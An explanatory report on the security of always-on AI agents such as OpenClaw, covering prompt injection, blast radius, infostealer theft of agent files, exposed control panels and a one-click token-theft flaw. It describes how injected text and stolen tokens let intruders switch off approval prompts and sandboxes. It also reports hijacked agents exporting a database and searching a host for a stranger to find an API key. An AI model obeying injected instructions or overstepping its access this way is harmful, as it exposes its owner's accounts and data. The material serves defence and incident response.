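# Always-on AI agents on personal and office hardware: threat models, blast radius and incident response

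## What an always-on agent is and how it works

An always-on agent is an AI assistant that keeps running, acts on messages and schedules without anyone opening it each time, and has standing access to accounts and tools. It is built around a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software passes messages to the model and carries out the actions specified in its output. An agent may therefore cancel an appointment or delete a file by mistake before its owner looks at the phone, whereas a chatbot's mistake usually stays on the screen until a person acts on it.

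Much of an always-on agent's work is domestic or clerical. *Your AI agent will run your errands*, by the journalist MK (October 2026), describes the setup of Danny John Kurian, an IT consultant in Bengaluru. One module tracks the expiry dates of his groceries, another reads his Gmail and summarises the previous day's important messages, and a third turns on his PC remotely and vacuums chosen rooms. Reading the mail requires a credential, meaning a password, key or token that lets its holder act as a user or program. The agent has to keep that credential on, or within reach of, its host (the computer, virtual machine or container on which it runs). Anyone who takes over the agent therefore also gains access to the mailbox, the PC and probably the vacuum cleaner.

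### Where OpenClaw came from

Kurian runs his modules on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that anyone can install on their own hardware. The developer Peter Steinberger released it in late 2025 as Clawdbot. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked for a new name because Clawdbot was too close to Claude. The project became Moltbot and then, in early 2026, OpenClaw. Microsoft's guidance for companies that want to find the program on their machines includes searches for all three names.

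Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026, according to MK, and OpenClaw moved to an independent non-profit foundation. By late August 2026, the OpenClaw Foundation had more than thirty organisations as donors and partners, including Amazon, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Tencent, and the project had published 647 security advisories. The developers caution that the advisory count records disclosures and does not measure how many exploitable defects remain. None of these figures counts installations, and Microsoft researchers wrote only that programs of this kind were "showing up fast in enterprise pilots". Hermes Agent, from the company Nous Research, is an open-source agent with much the same setup.

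### One request, from message to memory

Suppose an owner types "reschedule my meeting with Dana to Thursday" into WhatsApp. The message goes first to the gateway, the agent's control program, which checks who sent each message and passes it to the model and its tools. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* describes the gateway as a background process on the owner's machine or a rented server. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, one gateway handles all the message channels on a host, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and iMessage, and the operating system can restart it automatically if it stops. On channels that use its pairing mode, the gateway challenges senders it does not recognise.

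After accepting the message, the gateway adds it to a session, a continuing conversation with its own history, and handles that session's turns one at a time. OpenClaw then assembles the text that the model will read. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists the parts of the opening instructions: the project's base prompt, descriptions of the available skills, standing files from the agent's workspace and any settings for that run. The conversation so far and the new message follow. The model receives all of this as one long text, whether it runs on the host or at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

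A skill is an add-on of instructions and code that gives an agent a new ability. A calendar skill might contain plain-English instructions for finding free slots and a small program that connects to the calendar service. Owners find many skills on ClawHub, the project's public registry. Microsoft's researchers equate installing a skill with installing privileged code, because a skill usually runs with the agent's own access.

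The model can act on a calendar only by producing tool calls, which are structured pieces of output that name a tool and the values to pass to it. The first call might search for meetings with Dana. The surrounding software checks that the values have the right form, runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model reads the result and produces another call to move the meeting, and possibly a third to email Dana. The check on form will catch a malformed date, but it does not establish whether the owner wanted the change, so a well-formed request to delete every meeting on Thursday would also pass. Owners can require their own approval before the agent runs commands, and they can confine those commands to a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps them away from the rest of the host, but OpenClaw ships with both protections off.

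The calendar service accepts the change because the agent presents a valid token. The request may look the same whether the agent is acting for its owner or under someone else's control, and Microsoft's researchers note that such misuse often resembles legitimate automation.

After the agent replies through WhatsApp, a transcript of the session remains. The agent may also save a note, such as that its owner likes to keep Thursday mornings free. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes memory as plain text files, with one for the owner's preferences, one for long-term facts and decisions, and dated files for each day's working notes. The preference and long-term files load at the start of a session, so a sentence the agent saved in March can affect what it does in June. A background job called dreaming condenses useful material from the daily notes into the long-term file and leaves out items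 that OpenClaw has recorded as untrusted. Memory is part of the agent's persistent state, meaning the files it keeps between sessions. These also include behaviour instructions, configuration, schedules and installed skills.

MK describes a file, often named something like soul.md, that tells an agent what to value and what it must not do without asking first. The file is only text for the model to read, so it cannot enforce those limits. OpenClaw's developers make the same point about memory, which can record that an action needs approval "but it does not enforce policy". Enforcement has to come from approval settings and sandboxing, which work in code regardless of the model's output.

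The gateway can start a run without anyone sending a message. It can do so on a schedule, for a reminder or a recurring check, and other programs can trigger a run over the web. A nightly job that checks the calendar for clashes would read the day's new invitations, including anything else strangers had put in them, and might move meetings while the owner slept.

### Identity, execution and persistence

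Several steps in this sequence cross a trust boundary, a point where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one and should be checked. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies such boundaries at the gateway, the runtime that assembles the model's text, the tools, the skills and the stored sessions, and shows where problems can enter and spread.

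Microsoft's researchers instead divide the agent's security boundary by what an intruder could use. Identity means the tokens the agent works with, such as the calendar token. Execution means the tools that change something, such as the call that moved the meeting. Persistence means the ways a change can outlast the run that made it, such as a new task that the gateway will start every Monday. The division is most useful after something has gone wrong, because repairing one part leaves the others as they were. Revoking the calendar token deals with identity, but if an intruder has also added a scheduled task, that task will still run with whatever new token the owner supplies.

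The researchers draw the boundary around the whole running agent because it loads other people's code, reads untrusted text and acts with standing credentials, all in one place. OpenClaw's developers acknowledge that this is true of the default setup. They describe one gateway as one trust domain and advise people who do not trust one another to run separate gateways. OpenClaw can also be configured to run commands in a sandbox or on another machine that holds none of the gateway's standing credentials.

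### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data, such as an email or web page, but that causes it to follow someone else's instructions. For example, an invitation to the rescheduled meeting could contain a paragraph asking AI assistants for a copy of the owner's recent mail. Conventional software can prevent this kind of confusion. A program that queries a database can send its command separately from a user's input, and the database will not execute the input. A language model has no comparably strict separation. It receives the developer's instructions, the owner's message, the saved memories and the invitation as a single sequence of text, and its response depends on patterns it learned in training. Developers can label passages as untrusted and train models to disregard orders inside them, which makes an attack less likely to succeed but does not guarantee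 that it will fail. A useful agent also cannot disregard every request in its data, because it is expected to act on some of them, such as an email from Dana asking to meet on Friday instead.

According to *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (Xcelcor, 2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards make attacks through concealed web page text less likely without ruling them out. In June 2026, OpenAI added an optional Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT, which replaces live web browsing with cached pages and disables many other features that use the network, according to The News International's *OpenAI launches Lockdown Mode to block prompt injection attacks* (2026). This mode removes routes by which data could leave, even if the model fails to recognise an injected instruction, but it also makes ChatGPT less useful. Microsoft's researchers advise owners to assume that an agent that can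 browse the web and install extensions will eventually process malicious input, and to plan how to limit the damage and rebuild the agent as well as how to prevent attacks.

### Blast radius, lateral movement and the terms of defence

Blast radius is everything that someone could read, change or destroy with the access that a compromised or malfunctioning agent holds. For the agent that moved the meeting, this includes the calendar, the mailbox and any file that the agent's account on the host can open. The blast radius exists even when there is no intruder, and an owner can estimate it by listing the agent's accounts and permissions. Lateral movement is the use of access on one system to reach another, as when an intruder on the agent's host finds a key to a company's code repository and logs in there. It may leave traces, such as a login from an unfamiliar address. Every usable credential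 stored on the host adds to the blast radius and may give an intruder another system to move to.

A threat model is a written account of what to protect, who or what could harm it, how that harm could happen, and which controls apply. For the meeting agent, one entry might list the mailbox as the thing to protect, a stranger who can send invitations as the source of harm, the text of an invitation as the route, and the owner's approval of outgoing mail as the control. Isolation is a broader control that separates the agent's host, accounts and network from those that a failure must not affect. Egress control restricts which outside addresses and services a machine may contact, so an intruder who has found a password has fewer places to send it.

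Incident response is the organised work of detecting a compromise, containing it, removing its cause and restoring normal service. Containment stops further damage, for example by disconnecting the host and revoking credentials. Teams can rehearse incident response in a tabletop exercise, where they talk through their decisions in a simulated incident. In a functional drill, they carry out the real procedure on a test system, such as revoking a credential or restoring a backup.

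### Three places to run an agent

By late 2026, people were running always-on agents on their everyday computers, on dedicated machines, and on providers' computers. Where an agent runs determines what else is exposed if it fails and who must maintain the host.

An agent on a daily-use computer runs alongside its owner's documents, browser sessions and saved keys. Microsoft's researchers consider a standard personal or work computer unsuitable for OpenClaw. OpenClaw's developers are less concerned. They describe the default program as an assistant for a single trusted operator, and tell people who run it for themselves that the defaults suit them. The disagreement is partly about whose text to consider, since even a trustworthy owner may receive email from strangers, which the agent also reads. Responsibility for security falls on the owner, or on the employer if the agent runs at work. Microsoft's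 researchers write, "With a self-hosted runtime, you are responsible for the blast radius." The foundation signs its releases and publishes advisories, but the owner or employer has to install the fixes.

Other owners give the agent a machine of its own, such as a Mac mini or the $599 Otto One. MK also mentions hobbyists who use a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and people who rent a virtual server. Owners can then keep their personal files elsewhere, but an agent on a new Mac mini can still read all of its owner's mail if the owner has connected their main Gmail account. The protection therefore depends on the accounts and the network as well as the hardware, and Microsoft's minimum conditions combine a separate machine with dedicated credentials and non-sensitive data. The owner remains responsible for security and now has a second computer to maintain. Organisations can isolate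 agents more thoroughly. OpenAI runs its own persistent agents with sandboxing, a separate identity for the agent and monitoring, which is much more than most households will set up.

OpenAI's dots, launched on 29 September 2026, run on a provider's computers, and OpenAI is responsible for securing and updating the host. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and is available through ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams, as Keverenge reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026). At the launch, OpenAI listed scheduling meetings as one use, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, so a dot could handle the same request as the OpenClaw agent. OpenAI also promises a protected workspace for each dot and a separate check before it acts in *How we build safety, security, and privacy into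 dots* (2026).

The customer decides which apps to connect, what the dot may do on its own, and which logins to approve. These decisions became more important on 2 December 2026, when OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers and let the dots sign in to websites using saved passwords, with the user's approval. If the password comes from the password manager 1Password, OpenAI says that the model does not see it. But Xcelcor points out that the dot stays signed in until the session expires, so one approval can give it access to an account for longer than one task. In companies, administrators make some of the decisions about access. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, which covers a separate product for organisations, says that administrators can control who may use, build and publish agents. Microsoft's researchers describe a similar division of responsibility on managed platforms,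 where the provider maintains and updates the software while the customer controls identities, connections and data. If a dot follows an instruction hidden in a web page, the harm can still reach any account the customer has connected, even though the customer's laptop was never involved.

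## The theft of an agent's files: how one host leads to other systems

In February 2026 Hudson Rock, a company that tracks stolen credentials, reported that an infostealer had copied a victim's OpenClaw files from an infected computer. Infostealers are malware that searches a machine for passwords, browser sessions and other secrets and sends them to its operator. Alon Gal, Hudson Rock's chief technology officer, told The Hacker News that this one was probably a variant of Vidar, a ready-made infostealer in circulation since 2018.

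According to Hudson Rock, the malware had no component written for OpenClaw. It collected the agent's directory during a general sweep for files with certain extensions and directories with certain names. Hudson Rock calls the find inadvertent, but it also gives OpenClaw's directory as an example of the names in the sweep, so someone may already have added it to the malware's search list.

### What the files held

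The configuration file contained the victim's email address, the location of the agent's workspace and the gateway token, which programs use to show that they are allowed to send the agent requests. Someone with the token could pose as the owner's software, but from another machine this works only if the gateway accepts outside connections, as many did in early 2026.

A second file held the cryptographic keys that OpenClaw uses to recognise a paired device, including the private key, which should never leave the machine. An intruder with that key could sign messages as the victim's device. Hudson Rock thinks this might let the intruder pass checks that admit only known devices, and reach encrypted logs or paired cloud services. Changing an email password would not affect the key, so the owner would have to revoke the device itself.

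The malware also took the agent's behaviour instructions and memory files. The instructions were to be "bold with internal actions" such as reading and organising. Hudson Rock expects that the memory files held daily logs, private messages and upcoming appointments. A stranger cannot get into an account with these files alone, but can learn from them whom the owner works with and what the owner is waiting for, and the owner cannot revoke that knowledge.

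Another victim could lose more. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* lists what the directory may contain, including credentials for WhatsApp and other channels, tokens for connected services, and transcripts that can include pasted passwords and command output. The developers tell owners to treat disk access as the trust boundary. *ASTELD* (2026), a study that classifies agents by their design, found that OpenClaw stores keys and tokens in plain text. In January 2026, a researcher who examined exposed installations obtained credentials for various connected applications from the configuration file, according to MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attack techniques. Owners can now replace many of these entries with references to secrets stored elsewhere, but the developers warn that the agent can still read any plain-text copy left on the disk.

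### From theft to use

Hudson Rock observed only the theft. Its warning that an attacker could "orchestrate a total compromise of the user's digital identity" is based on an automated assessment of the stolen files by the company's own AI system. The company did not report that anyone had used the gateway token, signed a message with the device key or approached the people named in the memory files. It also did not say whether the victim's gateway was reachable from the internet. Hudson Rock sells services that alert companies to stolen credentials, so it has a commercial reason to stress the possible consequences of a theft.

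Evidence soon emerged that criminals saw a market for this kind of access. In *When OpenClaw, Your AI Personal Assistant, Becomes the Backdoor*, Simonovich (2026) describes a forum listing of 22 February that offered control of a chief executive's computer at a small British automation company for $25,000 in cryptocurrency. The seller, who had ten posts and no reputation on the forum, advertised the executive's OpenClaw assistant as part of the package, with its conversations, a Telegram bot token and keys to a share-trading account. Simonovich, whose employer sells tools for detecting such agents, does not report a buyer or any use of the keys.

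The clearest case of stolen credentials being used involved a different product, an online office suite from Context.ai whose AI agents could act in a customer's other applications. The agents did this with OAuth tokens, which let one program act in a user's account on another service without the password. In its *Security Update* (2026), Context.ai says that an intruder entered its cloud systems in March 2026, probably took some customers' tokens, and appears to have used one to enter the Google Workspace of Vercel, a company that hosts websites. Vercel was not a customer, but one of its employees had signed up with a work account and granted the agents "Allow All" permissions.

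According to Vercel (2026), the intruder took over the employee's Google account, used it to take over their Vercel account, then moved into Vercel's internal systems and decrypted customers' settings. Such settings often include passwords and keys for other services, so one broad grant of access to an AI agent let the intruder reach credentials belonging to companies that had never used Context.ai. Vercel told the affected customers to replace their passwords and keys, and did not close the incident until 16 October.

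The start of the chain is less certain. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* traces it to a Context.ai employee whose computer was infected with an infostealer in February, apparently while the employee was downloading game cheats. Hudson Rock calls the link "highly probable" because this was the only such infection it had on record for Context.ai. Trend Micro lists the infection as confirmed, with Hudson Rock among its sources, but Context.ai's statement does not mention an infostealer. The agents also ran on the provider's computers, so the case shows what someone can do with an agent's token, but it is weak evidence of how often thieves take one from a personal host.

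Criminals have also used stolen AI accounts simply to get computing time without paying. *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users' expense* (Arntz, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's warning to customers that someone had copied their login sessions with common infostealers and used up their allowance. The identity company Okta mentions a stolen key that cost an AI testing organisation $600,000 in credits. In these cases, the victims may have first learned of the theft from the bill.

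### Why an agent's host is useful for lateral movement

An intruder can copy an agent's credentials and use them from another machine, or take control of the agent or its host and work from there. Infostealers copy credentials quickly and automatically, but a service may reject a login from an unfamiliar address. An intruder who controls the agent or host sends requests from the usual machine, and can also reach systems that accept connections only from inside the office. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes a penetration test, an authorised attack by security staff, in which the testers gained control of an OpenClaw agent and asked it in ordinary language for data from an internal database. The agent connected to the database and exported the tables. The firewall at the edge of the network didn't stop this because the request came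 from a machine behind it.

The most obvious attraction for an intruder is that so many credentials are in one place. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists what such an agent needs to work: keys for the language model, credentials for the user's accounts, local files and plug-ins for outside services. Without the agent, an intruder might have to find these on several machines, or wait for the owner to log in to each service. SecurityScorecard, a company that rates organisations' security, wrote in an analysis quoted by The Hacker News that attackers need only "one exposed service that already has authority to act".

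Many of those credentials also stay valid for a long time, because an agent that checks the mail at three in the morning cannot wait for its owner to approve a login on a phone. It therefore keeps a credential that works without anyone present, often a refresh token, which a program exchanges for short-lived access tokens. A stolen access token may expire within the hour, but a refresh token can work for weeks or months unless someone revokes it. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) warns that attackers may reuse long-lived or plain-text credentials outside the environment for which the owner created them.

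An agent's memory saves an intruder much of the work of finding out where to go next. An intruder in an unfamiliar company normally has to learn which systems matter, who approves payments and how colleagues write to one another. An assistant in daily use may have notes on all of this. Simonovich argues that the executive in the forum listing had in effect done the intruder's research by telling the assistant about his family, his finances and his company's projects.

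An intruder can also use an always-on host at any hour, whereas a laptop is often closed. The owner expects the agent to read hundreds of messages, open files and call outside services overnight, so an intruder doing the same things may not stand out. An access log will show that the agent's account opened a folder, but probably not on whose behalf.

### Counting the blast radius of one office assistant

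Suppose a firm of 40 people gives its office manager an always-on agent that runs on a small computer in the office. The example is invented, but the method works for any agent. The agent has six connections, each of which gives direct access to one system. Most of those systems contain or accept something that gives access to others.

| Connection | Opens directly | Opens in turn | Number in turn |
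|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | The manager's email | Outside accounts that allow a password reset by email alone, three of them supplier portals | 8 |
| Chat | The firm's chat workspace | Shared logins that colleagues have posted in messages | 2 |
| Calendar | The manager's calendar | Nothing further | 0 |
| Code repository | The code for the firm's website | The build service, the cloud account and the customer database | 3 |
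| File share | The shared drive | Supplier portals whose logins are in a spreadsheet | 4 |
| Shell | The host | The accounting server, the backup store, the door-entry system and the cloud account | 4 |

The last column adds up to 21, but four systems appear twice. Three supplier portals can be reached through both the mailbox and the spreadsheet, and the cloud account can be reached through both the repository and a key saved on the host. Counting each system once leaves 17. Adding the six direct connections, the only ones the manager remembers making, brings the blast radius to 23 systems.

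The manager has never asked the agent to edit the website or run a command, so the firm removes the repository and the shell. Removing only the repository would cut the count by three, because the agent's access to the host would still open the cloud account. Removing only the shell would cut it by four, because the cloud account could still be reached through the repository. Removing both cuts it by eight, to 15, because no route to the cloud account remains. An owner who removes permissions one at a time and sees little change may still have left open a route to something important.

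The recount assumes that the firm revokes the repository token as well as disconnecting the tool, because a copied token would otherwise still work. It also covers only misuse through the agent. An intruder who controls the host itself can still reach the three office systems and the saved cloud key after the agent loses its shell, so the count falls only from 23 to 20. To reduce it further, the firm would have to change what the machine stores and which parts of the network it can contact.

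A count gives the door-entry system the same weight as the customer database, although they are not equally important. It also leaves out people, even though anyone who controls the mailbox can write to all 40 staff in the manager's name. The count is still useful because, to make it, the firm has to look for second steps such as the spreadsheet of logins. It also shows that one permission gives access to nine of the 15 remaining systems, the mailbox and the eight accounts it opens, although the spreadsheet also opens three of those accounts.

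### What an agent adds to an ordinary infection

Infostealers were taking browser sessions and saved passwords long before anyone installed an agent. Okta examined stolen data from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries, which criminals gave away on Telegram in August 2026 as a free sample. About 71% of the machines (4,144) had Google login tokens, and 9,213 of the 9,829 Google tokens had not expired on the day of release. Some of the unexpired tokens would still have failed, for instance where an employer accepts logins only from approved addresses. But a Google session can open mail, calendar and files, so many of these victims could have had all three exposed with or without an agent.

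An agent does not give malware a new way onto the machine. Gen Digital, which makes consumer security software, makes this point about its own findings on data theft from AI coding tools. An agent with a separate mailbox and two narrow permissions may hold much less for a thief to take than its owner's browser does.

The difference is partly that an agent's files can hold credentials a browser seldom stores, such as bot tokens, keys for cloud services and logins to internal systems. Okta found only 24 working keys for AI services in the whole sample, roughly one for every 245 machines. Credentials in an agent's files also tend to be less well protected. Chrome encrypts sensitive browser data, though malware developers soon found ways around that. It has also begun to support sessions tied to one device, which a thief cannot use on another, but few websites support them so far. A plain-text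 key in an agent's configuration file has neither protection, although some providers let customers cap its spending or restrict the addresses that may use it.

An agent can add to the risk in two more ways, depending on how the owner has set it up. Running it on its own Mac mini puts valuable credentials on a machine that might otherwise have none. If an intruder can reach the gateway, they get the files and also a working assistant that is already set up to search the mail and find documents. The objection is largely right for someone who keeps everything in one Google account and gives the agent access to nothing else. It is much weaker for the office manager, whose agent could reach a customer database that she had never opened in her browser.

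### How common the threat is

Hudson Rock's prediction that malware developers would write modules specifically for agents' files has partly come true. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) reports findings by the security company Symantec on Aoki, an infostealer that first appeared in 2026. Early versions did not target AI tools, but by October new versions were collecting tokens and session files for Claude, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and several others. Their theft can expose the code repositories and cloud services linked to an account. Gen Digital names two more infostealers that behave similarly, but its figures count detections, which include attempts that its software blocked. Both accounts mainly concern coding assistants. Coker does not list OpenClaw, and there is still little evidence of malware aimed specifically at always-on agents.

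The largest body of evidence on credential theft in general is Verizon's annual study of data breaches. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, according to Security Point Break (2026). Attackers first got in through a software flaw in 31% of cases, up from 20% a year earlier, and through stolen credentials in 13%. Stolen credentials had been the most common way in in every earlier edition, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), but part of their fall reflects a change in how Verizon classifies cases. The figures also cover only how attackers first enter a network, and an agent's credentials may matter more for moving from there to other systems. The incidents date from November 2024 to October 2025, before OpenClaw's release, so the study cannot show the effect of such agents.

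SpyCloud, which sells protection against stolen credentials, highlights another Verizon finding that 73% of ransomware victims had an infostealer infection or a credential leak in the year before the attack, half of them within 95 days. This fits with criminals buying stolen logins and using them to get in. But small organisations in the data had a median of seven leaks a year and larger ones 20, so many victims would have had a recent leak even if it played no part in the attack.

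Intruders have begun to use AI. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Only 54 (6.5%) had used Claude for lateral movement. Their average risk score was 56.4 on Anthropic's 100-point scale, compared with 46.8 for all the accounts. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Anthropic chose accounts it had enough detail about, and it acknowledges that better detection may explain some of the increase. Because the sample covers only known offenders on one company's service, it can't be used to estimate a rate for intrusions in general.

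AI can also shorten the time a defender has to react. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a financially motivated attacker who used a group of AI agents working together to compromise thousands of credentials in that time. At that speed, the office manager's firm could lose every account on its list overnight.

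## The one-click takeover of OpenClaw and its exposed control interfaces

The infostealer that copied an agent's files had to be running on the victim's computer, but in January 2026 it emerged that a stranger could take over some OpenClaw agents without any malware. Hundreds of owners had left OpenClaw's control interface open to the internet. This is a web page where the owner chats with the agent and reads or changes its settings. Within days, a second finding showed that even owners who had kept the page private could lose control of the agent by opening one web link.

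### The open control interfaces

MITRE dates the first finding to 25 January. The researcher who found the hundreds of open interfaces read stored credentials and ran an agent's skills by typing requests into the chat window. This led to root access (full administrative control) inside the container where the agent ran. *Moltbot security alert exposed Clawdbot control panels risk credential leaks* (Constantinescu, 2026) described the pages as live administrative panels. According to HackingPassion, Jamieson O'Reilly of the security company Dvuln found more than 1,800 of them within seconds on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. Eight had no authentication.

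In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz tested what a visitor to his own installation could get by asking the agent. His first request produced the configuration file, which did not contain the key for Anthropic's models. When he asked again, the agent searched the host until it found the key.

OpenClaw's gateway accepts connections only from its own machine by default, and the project recommends an encrypted tunnel for remote access. Cruz thinks many owners rented a cloud server, wanted to reach the agent from anywhere, and found a tunnel too much trouble. When they opened the gateway to the network, they got an error message because the control interface does not identify remote devices over unencrypted connections. Some then switched off the device check. Others installed a reverse proxy, a program that receives outside requests and forwards them to the gateway. Every forwarded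 request appeared to come from the gateway's own machine, so the gateway could treat a stranger as the owner.

Early versions also let owners run the gateway with no password or token. The maintainers removed that option in the first release under the OpenClaw name, at the end of January. Cruz found that the new version still accepted a one-letter password, and that people were still installing the older Moltbot version.

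### Why the scan counts differ

Several companies then tried to count installations that anyone could reach. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports a rise from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week. Cruz's employer, Bitsight, scanned the whole internet daily for almost two weeks. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports more than 40,000 in the first 24 hours of the company's scanning. Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, gives a far higher figure from SecurityScorecard. At the end of March, a security blog ran a new search of Censys data for CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

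| Date in 2026 | Reported by | Method | Installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | Search for control pages with either of the two older names in the title | 21,639 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | Daily scans of the default port, with all distinct installations added up | Over 30,000 |
| February, first 24 hours of scanning | SecurityScorecard | The company's own internet scans | Over 40,000 |
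| 12 February | Constantinescu | Later total from SecurityScorecard's scans | Over 135,000 |
| Late March | *ASTELD* | Figure repeated from reported "live checks" | About 500,000 or more |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | Censys data, matching the software's characteristic responses on four ports | 63,070 |

Some of the spread is real growth, since people were installing OpenClaw very quickly in those weeks, and the rest comes from how the installations were counted. Cruz's total includes installations that were online for a single day, whereas a one-day count leaves out any that have since gone offline. A search for the two older names misses pages that already carry the new one. Totals also depend on whether they count installations or internet addresses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives SecurityScorecard's early figure as 40,214 installations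 on 28,663 internet addresses.

Two comparisons of these counts point in opposite directions, and neither establishes a trend. CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell by about 53%, helped by patching and safer settings, but it compares February's 135,000 with the 63,070 of 31 March, and those figures come from different companies' scanners. Censys' own counts rose nearly threefold between January and March, but they used different searches. The 500,000 figure is about eight times what Censys data showed at around the same time and deserves the least weight. The better-documented counts agree that tens of thousands of installations were reachable in both February and March.

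### Exposed and compromised installations

A scanner records that a machine responds to it. Cardiet (2026) points out in *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* that people used "exposed" for three kinds of installation: those that were merely reachable, those a search engine could recognise as OpenClaw, and those a stranger could enter without valid credentials. Only the last kind is dangerous without a further step, such as guessing a password or exploiting a software flaw. Censys found that most of the pages it could see still required a token.

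SecurityScorecard also checked the 40,214 installations for software flaws, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that 12,812 of them (about 32%) were open to attacks that run commands on the host. The magazine reports that 63% were vulnerable in some way, while SecurityScorecard's own article gives 35.4%, so these figures need a date and a definition. The company linked 549 installations (1.4%) to earlier breach activity. That is a reason to investigate them, but it does not establish that anyone got in through OpenClaw, and a rented server may have inherited an IP address already linked to a breach.

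Some takeovers probably happened. Marr, in *Clawdbot (Moltbot)*, reports compromised installations at several cloud providers. Cruz quotes the operators of a honeypot, a decoy set up to attract intruders, who saw the first probes within minutes. The more capable intruders ignored the AI model and targeted the gateway directly. According to CyberDesserts, the monitoring company GreyNoise saw 9,993 IP addresses probing OpenClaw's default port on 31 March and classed 3,282 of them as malicious, though other software also uses that port.

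Closing the port removes an instance from these counts but leaves the agent with every permission it had. CyberDesserts warns security teams not to treat a clean scan as proof of safety. The next flaw, for example, worked against gateways that no internet scanner could detect.

### CVE-2026-25253

The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-25253 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities and has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. It affected every version of OpenClaw before 2026.1.29. GitLab's advisory *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) explains that the control interface accepted a gateway address from a web link, connected to that address without asking, and sent it the owner's gateway token. An attacker could therefore use a malicious link to obtain the token, then use the token to change the real gateway's settings and run commands.

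The attack worked even when the gateway accepted only local connections. That setting blocks connections from other machines, but the owner's browser runs on the same machine as the gateway and loads pages written by strangers. The browser opened the outgoing connection that carried the token, and it could also let an outside page connect to the local gateway and use the stolen token there.

depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) is the finder's own account. The company's automated code-analysis system flagged the weakness, and one of its researchers combined it with another to build a working demonstration. The victim had only to visit a web page, and the rest took milliseconds. depthfirst sells this kind of analysis, but its finding doesn't rest on its word alone, since a second person had reported the same bug to the maintainers.

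There is much less evidence that criminals used the one-click attack. On 3 February, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, rated its technical impact as total but listed only a proof of concept under exploitation (GCVE, 2026). CISA also judged that attackers could not fully automate the attack, which fits with their needing to get each owner to open a page. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* mentions no confirmed widespread exploitation.

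### Why the approval prompts and the sandbox failed together

OpenClaw's approval prompts, which depthfirst says were on by default at the time, and its optional sandbox should have limited the damage. But the stolen token gave its holder the right to administer both, so an intruder could turn them off through the same interface that accepted the token, without finding a hole in the sandbox or tricking the owner into approving anything.

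A second protection adds security only if it can fail separately from the first. Suppose an intruder has a one in ten chance of getting past the approval prompt and, independently, a one in ten chance of escaping the sandbox. The chance of doing both is one in a hundred. But if one token can switch off both, the intruder's chance is that of stealing the token, and a third protection that the same token can switch off would not lower it. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* also attributes the risk to the close coupling of gateway authentication with control over what the agent may execute.

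OpenClaw's control interface is also where the owner chats with the agent, so the browser keeps an administrator's token available for everyday use. Other systems, such as home routers, also have administrators who can turn off their protections, but most people open their router's settings only a few times a year, with a password they use for nothing else. Prompt injection is another way to turn off OpenClaw's protections if the agent can edit its own settings. MITRE's table of techniques has a separate entry for changing an agent's configuration.

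A control outside the agent can keep working after an intruder takes over the gateway. For example, the office manager's firm might use an online accounting service that gives the agent a token for reading invoices but not making payments. The intruder could switch off every prompt and rewrite the agent's instructions, but a payment request would still fail because the accounting service checks the token on its own computers. To change that, the intruder would need the accounting administrator's login, so the firm must keep that login off the agent's host. Network rules enforced by a separate firewall work the same way.

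Limits enforced outside the agent are coarse. The read-only token still exposes every invoice, and the accounting service cannot check whether the owner wanted a particular one opened. An approval prompt can catch an unwanted request as long as the gateway is intact, so it is still worth having. But any limit that has to survive a takeover of the agent must be set and enforced somewhere that neither the agent nor anyone holding its credentials can change.

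### Fixes and later flaws

The maintainers fixed CVE-2026-25253 quickly. The control interface now requires the owner's confirmation before it connects to a new gateway address, which stops the silent theft but relies on the owner to notice a strange address. depthfirst also advised owners to replace their tokens if they suspected a leak. According to Techzine, the same release fixed two other flaws, one in the Mac app (severity score 7.8) and a sandbox escape (8.8). Most of the installations scanners had found were still running older versions.

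*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, Texas A&M University, 2026) classifies 470 security advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April. Of these, 121 concerned the gateway, including seven rated critical and 47 rated high, and another 119 concerned the connections to messaging services. Only 11 concerned the text that the model reads, where prompt injection happens. They still matter, because an injected instruction can cause the model to make a tool call that the software treats as legitimate.

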